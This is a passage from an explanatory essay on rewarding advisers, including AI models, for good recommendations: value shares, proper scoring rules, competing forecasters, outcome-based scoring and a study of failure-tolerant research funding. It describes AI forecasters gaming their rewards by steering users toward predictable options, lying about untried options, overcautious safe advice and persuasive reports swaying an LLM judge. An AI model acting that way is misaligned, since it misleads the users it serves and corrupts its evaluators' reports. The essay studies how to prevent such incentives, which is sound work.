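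*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes the desired level of risk as an input. It measures risk by conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst 5% of cases, or another chosen share. In principle, an adviser trained this way could use a different level of risk for each user.

Changing the adviser's attitude to its own reward would not correct a success-rate reward, however. Suppose the adviser receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and values those rewards at u(1) and u(0). Its expected utility from an option is

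u(0) + p × [u(1) − u(0)]

As long as the adviser prefers success to failure, its expected utility rises with p, the probability that its recommendation succeeds, whatever its attitude to risk. Even a risk-loving adviser would therefore recommend the café contract.

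## Rewards that pay for value and what they cost

The most direct way to make an adviser care about the size of a success is to pay the adviser a share of it. Suppose the adviser receives 1% of the baker's gains next year and pays 1% of the baker's losses. The expected reward is then $95 for recommending Safe (the café contract), $220 for Middle and $310 for Bold (the second shop), which is the same order as the options' expected values.

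A share also removes the adviser's reason to exaggerate. If the adviser talked the baker into opening a second shop with only a 5% chance of success, the baker would lose $11,500 on average and the adviser would lose $115.

The adviser has to share the losses too. An adviser who received 1% of the gains and bore none of the losses would expect $350 from the buyout of the struggling rival and only $240 from Middle, although the buyout loses the baker $4,000 on average. An adviser who can't afford to hand over money could receive a fixed fee of $600, less 1% of any loss. The fee covers the adviser's share of the buyout's worst loss, and it doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every recommendation.

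An adviser paid a share of each client's gain can still choose clients who have more to gain. One percent of a large bakery's gain is worth more than one percent of a small one's, so the evaluator still has to assign clients or adjust for how much each stood to gain.

### Paying in utility

A share of the dollars leads the adviser to recommend Bold to everyone. That includes the baker with $30,000 in savings, for whom Middle is best and Bold is worse than doing nothing. To serve her, the reward has to follow her utility, which was the logarithm of her wealth. The evaluator could pay

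$1,000 × ln(wealth afterwards / wealth before)

The expected reward is then $273 for Safe, $435 for Middle and −$232 for Bold, so the adviser recommends Middle. For the baker with $300,000, Bold has the highest expected reward under the same formula.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a suitable formula exists for a broad class of preferences. They note that the adviser doesn't need to know what the user prefers, because the formula already reflects it. But somebody has to write the formula, which is often difficult. Hudson notes that an outcome can also change what the user wants or her ability to report it. Three years of engineering might change the pupil's idea of a good career, and it isn't obvious whether the school should then judge the counsellor by the pupil's old wishes or her new ones.

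### Why the reward has to be a share

The baker might like to pay for an accurate forecast as well as for her gain, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this conflicts with getting the best recommendation. If a reward always favours recommending the best option, it must rise linearly with the utility the user ends up with. Besides the recommendation, such a reward can strictly reward honesty only about that option's expected utility.

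Suppose dollars measure utility and the baker has two options of equal value. One earns $20,000 for certain, and the other has an even chance of earning $40,000 or nothing. If an honest adviser expected a higher reward for recommending the certain option, the baker could improve the gamble by a few dollars, making it the better option, and the adviser would still recommend the certain $20,000. Preventing this requires the expected reward for honest advice to be the same for both options. That reward can depend on an option's expected utility but not on how predictable the option is.

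The reward therefore can't favour a good description of the risk. Consider a plan that will earn nothing, $20,000 or $40,000, and an adviser who says that each has a one-third chance. The average reward for that forecast changes in a straight line as the true probabilities change. If it were lower when the true probabilities were 10%, 80% and 10% than when they were equal, it would have to be higher when they were 45%, 10% and 45%. All three plans are worth $20,000 on average, so an honest adviser earns the same average reward for each. An adviser with the 45–10–45 plan would then gain by falsely claiming equal chances. The only way to prevent this is to make the average reward for the equal-chances forecast the same for all three plans.

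The reward must be a straight-line function of utility for the same reason. A certain $20,000 is worth as much as an even chance of $40,000 or nothing, so the reward after an outcome of $20,000 must be halfway between the rewards after outcomes of $40,000 and nothing. The proof does not cover forecasts that assign zero probability to an outcome, and a rule can still penalize such a forecast if that outcome occurs.

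Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every reward of this kind amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's project. The baker might give the adviser 1% of her gain and offer further slices of 0.1%, the first for $5, the second for $10, and so on. An adviser who recommends Bold expects each slice to pay $31 and buys six. One who recommends Middle buys four, and one who recommends Safe buys one. The baker can work out the gain the adviser expects, to within $5,000, from the number of slices bought. If she knows that the shop will either earn $150,000 or lose $20,000, she can also estimate its chance of success. She must not let the adviser bet against her, since an adviser who profits from a loss has a reason to recommend a plan that loses money.

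Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a formula that does the same job without any trading. The adviser recommends an option and states its expected utility U, the user takes it and gets utility u, and the adviser receives

2U × u − U²

If the adviser states an expected utility of U for an option whose true expected utility is V, the adviser's expected reward is V² − (U − V)², which is highest when U = V. When utility is 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, the formula becomes Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule.

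The formula needs a sensible zero point, because squaring turns an expected loss into a positive reward. The village stall has an expected value of −19.7, in thousands of dollars, which squares to 388, far more than Safe's 90. An adviser would therefore earn more by recommending the stall than by recommending Safe, even while honestly stating the stall's expected loss. If the evaluator adds 20 to every payoff, so that the worst of these outcomes counts as 0, the expected rewards become 870 for Safe, 1,764 for Middle, 2,601 for Bold and almost nothing for the stall.

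In a prediction market, traders earn money by correcting the current forecast, and those who move it furthest towards the truth earn most. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, because of the theorem, a user with several advisers generally can't pay them this way. If two pieces of information lead to the same expected utility, she must pay the same for both on average, even if one changed her decision and the other only confirmed it. They suggest estimating beforehand how useful each adviser's information is likely to be and setting each share accordingly.

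### How many cases it takes to see value

A value share requires a figure from each case, rather than the yes or no that is enough for a success rate, and the figures vary far more. For example, a single result from a second shop is a poor estimate of its average of $31,000.

One can estimate how many cases an evaluator needs before the difference between two options stands out from chance. A common standard is that the difference should be at least two standard errors. If d is the true difference between the averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single results, the number of cases for each option is

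n = 4 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

The standard deviation of payoffs is about $78,000 for Bold and $2,000 for Safe, and their average payoffs differ by $21,500, so 53 cases of each are needed. The success rates are 0.30 for Bold and 0.95 for Safe, so three cases of each are enough.

| Comparison | Cases of each, by payoff | Cases of each, by success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and Safe | 53 | 3 |
| Bold and Middle | 324 | 20 |

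If each adviser sees ten clients a year, an evaluator comparing payoffs would need more than five years to learn that the adviser who recommends second shops does more good. An evaluator comparing success rates could tell the two advisers apart within months, but would rank the wrong one first. This speed probably helps explain why organisations keep using success rates, even when everyone involved knows that some successes matter more than others.

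Rarer and larger successes make the problem worse. If the second shop had a 3% chance of earning $1.68 million and still lost $20,000 otherwise, its expected value would again be $31,000, but the evaluator would need about 730 cases of each option. A developer who trains a model on many thousands of simulated clients can collect that many cases, but a school or a bank usually can't.

The adviser's pay also varies with the outcome: with a 1% share, an adviser who recommends Bold earns $1,500 in three cases out of ten and pays $200 in the other seven. A risk-averse adviser may therefore prefer to recommend Middle. Chen and colleagues assume that the adviser is risk-neutral, which they argue is reasonable when the reward is small. But a small share may matter less to the adviser than a reputation for never being wrong.

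### Choosing every option some of the time

In the other designs, the adviser still gives a forecast, and the rewards are meant to keep it honest so that the user can apply her own preferences. The main obstacle is that an adviser can lie about an option that nobody then tries, so the lie is not tested.

Even a market doesn't remove this obstacle. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast is two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. The expert earns points for improving the forecast of whichever option the company picks. If the expert is honest about both, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert is honest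 about solar but says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths.

Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can strictly reward honesty about every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. The evaluator then divides the adviser's score by the probability that the user would choose the option they took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions count for proportionally more when marked.

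The baker could choose at random, giving the option that looks best a 90% chance and each of the other two a 5% chance. The score for an unlikely option is multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets its 5% chance of being chosen. On average, the adviser earns the sum of the scores for all three forecasts, whichever option the baker favours. With the quadratic score, an honest adviser earns 0.905 + 0.52 + 0.58 = 2.005. The lie that used to work, a 10% chance for Bold and 25% for Middle, now lowers the total to 1.68.

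This honesty requires the baker to sometimes take an option she knows is worse. When Bold is her favourite, her expected gain falls from $31,000 to about $29,500. If the village stall is on the list, she must occasionally open it. She can make the unattractive options very unlikely, but the score for an option with a one in a thousand chance of being chosen is multiplied by a thousand, which makes the adviser's pay extremely erratic.

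Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad option when a random draw selects it, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Training AI models with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data. The method is probably most practical in simulations, where trying a bad option harms nobody.

### Advisers who compete

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more forecasters about every option and pay each for being more accurate than the others. If s is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier or logarithmic score, a is the option that the user takes and n is the number of forecasters, then forecaster i receives

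Sᵢ = s(forecast of i for a) − the average of s over the other n − 1 forecasts for a

The forecasters' rewards add up to zero. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the user towards a predictable option, because the other forecasters can predict it just as easily.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a single adviser with a logarithmic score gained by forecasting 20% instead of 50% for option A, which led the user to take the worse option B. If a second forecaster says 50% for A, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each option, she takes A. The evaluator can then test the false forecast, and the dishonest forecaster loses an average of 0.097 points to the honest one. If a forecaster instead gives too high a forecast for B, the user may take B, but the honest forecaster again gains points on average.

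Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the user gets her preferred option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this for all preferences the user might have. The main advantage over a value share is that nobody has to write down the user's utility function.

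Suppose some intensive care patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Whether a patient dies is easier to predict without the care, so a single forecaster with a symmetric score does best if the hospital withholds it. To bring that about, the forecaster honestly reports a 90% risk without the care and falsely reports a higher risk with it. In a competition, a rival who reports 20% for patients given the care would take points from the forecaster who lied.

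Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks. A separate network with random settings determined the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight variables describing the situation. A simulated user chose among the actions based on the forecasts, and Hudson deliberately let training take account of how a forecast changed her choice. Models trained without competition became the most accurate on the actions the user took, because their forecasts led her to choose predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's utility levelled off. With competition, accuracy and utility both kept rising.

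In a second experiment, Hudson started from models that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive for it did. The results are encouraging, but the environment was tiny and artificial.

The assumption that forecasters know the same things also matters. Suppose both forecasters know A's chance is 50%, but only the first knows that B's is 25%, while the second believes it is 45%. The user averages their forecasts. If both report what they believe, she takes A and neither earns anything. If the first forecaster instead claims that A's chance is 19%, A's average falls to 34.5%, while B's is 35%. She then takes B, so the lie about A is never tested, and the first forecaster earns 0.04 points on the Brier score for knowing more about B.

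Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem for several experts explains why such gaps appear. It shows that only shares are safe when any expert might know something that overturns what the others have said. Hudson avoids the theorem by assuming shared knowledge, and leaves looser versions of the assumption to future work. Two copies of one AI model nearly satisfy the assumption, but they are also likely to make the same mistakes, in which case neither loses anything to the other.

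### Outcomes that happen whatever the user does

Some decisions depend on an event that everyone can observe afterwards. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony in either the town park or a private banquet hall. Her choice does not affect whether it rains.

Suppose the park is worth 10 to the mayor if the day is dry and −6 if it rains, and the hall is worth 4 in any weather. An adviser who earns a point for every ceremony that stays dry will always recommend the hall. But the evaluator can see the weather and calculate what each venue would have been worth. If the adviser's reward is the value of the recommended venue in that weather, recommending the hall always earns 4. With a 20% chance of rain, recommending the park earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 on average. The adviser now recommends the park whenever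 the chance of rain is below 37.5%, which is also the best rule for the mayor.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) includes this kind of score in a general theory of paid advice from language models. The score works even if the mayor ignores the recommendation, and it shows how much value is lost through excessive caution. An adviser who recommends the hall before a dry day earns 4 when 10 was available. Advice about which listed shares to buy can be scored the same way, because the evaluator can look up the price of every share, including those the client didn't buy.

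The baker sees only the outcome of the chosen option. Della Penna says this kind of scoring breaks down in that situation when the user simply follows the advice. The evaluator then needs one of the other designs. The results of similar shops elsewhere might substitute for the unseen outcome, as long as the adviser doesn't choose which shops count as similar.

Della Penna's broader proposal, settlement factorization, separates the record used to set an adviser's pay from anything the adviser wrote. A firm that hires an AI agent to move its computer systems could use the agent's report to choose a plan, but should base the agent's pay on hidden tests and later audits. If the same language model reads the persuasive report and then judges the result, the report may influence the verdict.

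If a report can influence the judge, the advantage of honest advice over the best lie shrinks by at most 2Lε. Here L is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments, and ε is the most by which the judge's chance of giving any verdict can differ from that of a judge the report can't influence. For example, if payments range over $100 and ε is 5 percentage points, the advantage shrinks by at most $10. An honest adviser who was $15 ahead of the best lie would still be at least $5 ahead.

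An adviser may also care which option the user picks. If a lie would bring the adviser $8 in private benefits, the remaining $5 is no longer enough to guarantee honesty. Doubling every payment restores the guarantee. The advantage rises to $30 and the possible loss to $20, leaving $10, which is more than the $8. But higher pay can't compensate for a judge who is too easy to influence. If ε were 8 points, the possible loss would be $16 against an advantage of $15, and doubling the payments would double both, so the loss would still be larger.

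Boutilier instead adjusts the payment to account for the adviser's private interests. In the example, the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall and benefits if the mayor books it. The mayor can pay him an amount that, combined with this benefit, gives him the same incentives as a proper scoring rule. She has to know how much the booking is worth to him, and if she doesn't, she can limit the harm but not guarantee honesty. The payment after failure in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* is similar, but it offsets the reputation the adviser would lose.

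### Judging the advice before the outcome

An evaluator could ignore the outcome and judge whether the recommendation was sensible given what the adviser knew. The baker's adviser would submit the options considered, the evidence, the estimated chances and the payoffs, and the evaluator would check whether Bold was a reasonable choice. A shop that failed through bad luck would not count against the adviser.

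This removes most of the noise. Each percentage point in the shop's chance of success is worth $1,700, so a reviewer whose estimate is typically wrong by 10 points misjudges the shop's value by about $17,000. That error is large, but much smaller than the $78,000 standard deviation of actual results. If the value of the café contract is already known, and reviewers' errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, three reviews are enough to separate Bold from Safe by two standard errors. Doing the same with outcomes takes 53 of them.

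Errors that all fall on one side are much more harmful. Bold is worth more than Safe if its chance of success is above about 17%. A reviewer who believes that second shops succeed only 15% of the time will mark down every recommendation of one, and further reviews won't correct the mistake, because the reviewer never looks at what happened. This is Silver and Sutton's case against prejudgement. Reviewers can also overrate a plan, since an adviser who writes persuasively can make a weak one look strong.

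Reviewers also find it hard to ignore an outcome they know. In the 1980s, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient had died. The review therefore has to happen before the result arrives, or the evaluator has to hide it from the reviewer.

An evaluator can use each kind of evidence to correct the other. The evaluator can judge each recommendation by the adviser's estimates of probabilities and payoffs, then mark down the adviser's later estimates if outcomes across many cases show that the earlier ones were too high. This still can't test the estimates for options that no client tries.

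### Leaving the choice to the user

The adviser could also give the user the table of success chances and payoffs for Safe, Middle and Bold instead of picking an option. The bakers with $8,000, $30,000 and $300,000 in savings would then choose differently from the same figures, each applying her own attitude to risk, so the evaluator wouldn't need to know how much any of them fears a loss. An adviser who earns the same whichever option the user picks also has less reason to favour safe advice.

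A flat fee achieves that indifference, but it doesn't reward the work of getting the figures right. Any score for accuracy brings back the incentive to misreport options the user won't take, unless the evaluator adds random choice, competition or an outcome that occurs whatever the user chooses. The adviser also decides what goes into the table, and none of these scores penalizes leaving out the second shop, because the omission isn't a false forecast.

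Some users don't want a table. The baker may have hired an adviser because she finds it hard to weigh chances against payoffs. A reasonable compromise is to recommend the option that fits what she has said about her savings and plans, and to show the alternatives next to it. She can then see that the recommendation of Middle depends on her savings, and correct any mistake about them.

### Research funding that tolerates failure

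These designs come mostly from mathematics and small simulations. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso published a field study of how American medical researchers respond when a funder tolerates early failure. The researchers choose and carry out their own projects, so they are not pure advisers, but they face a similar choice between safe and risky options.

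The study compares two funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically supports a specific project for a few years, and a scientist whose early results disappoint has trouble renewing the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, supports individual scientists rather than specific projects. It appointed them for five years at a time, let them change direction, was lenient at the first review, and continued funding for a period after dropping someone.

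Azoulay and his colleagues compared how output changed for 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and for 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and worked under the usual NIH rules. The economists gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment.

By the study's estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of publications by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more flops, defined in the study as articles with fewer citations than the same scientist's least successful earlier work. One would expect more results at both extremes if the scientists had moved to riskier projects. An evaluator who counted only the share of articles that reached a modest standard could have missed the benefit.

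The main objection is that HHMI did not appoint people at random. Its reviewers looked for scientists who were about to do important work, and may have spotted promise that doesn't appear in publication records. Weighting the comparison group can balance past publications and prizes, but not a reviewer's correct hunch about an unfinished experiment. Some of the 96% could therefore reflect HHMI's skill at choosing people.

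Prestige could also have attracted citations to work that was no better than before. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this in a later study of articles that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. Citations to those articles rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment, so prestige probably explains little of the difference. Money is harder to rule out, because HHMI gave its scientists generous funding as well as longer contracts and more freedom. The earlier study cannot separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of these other benefits.
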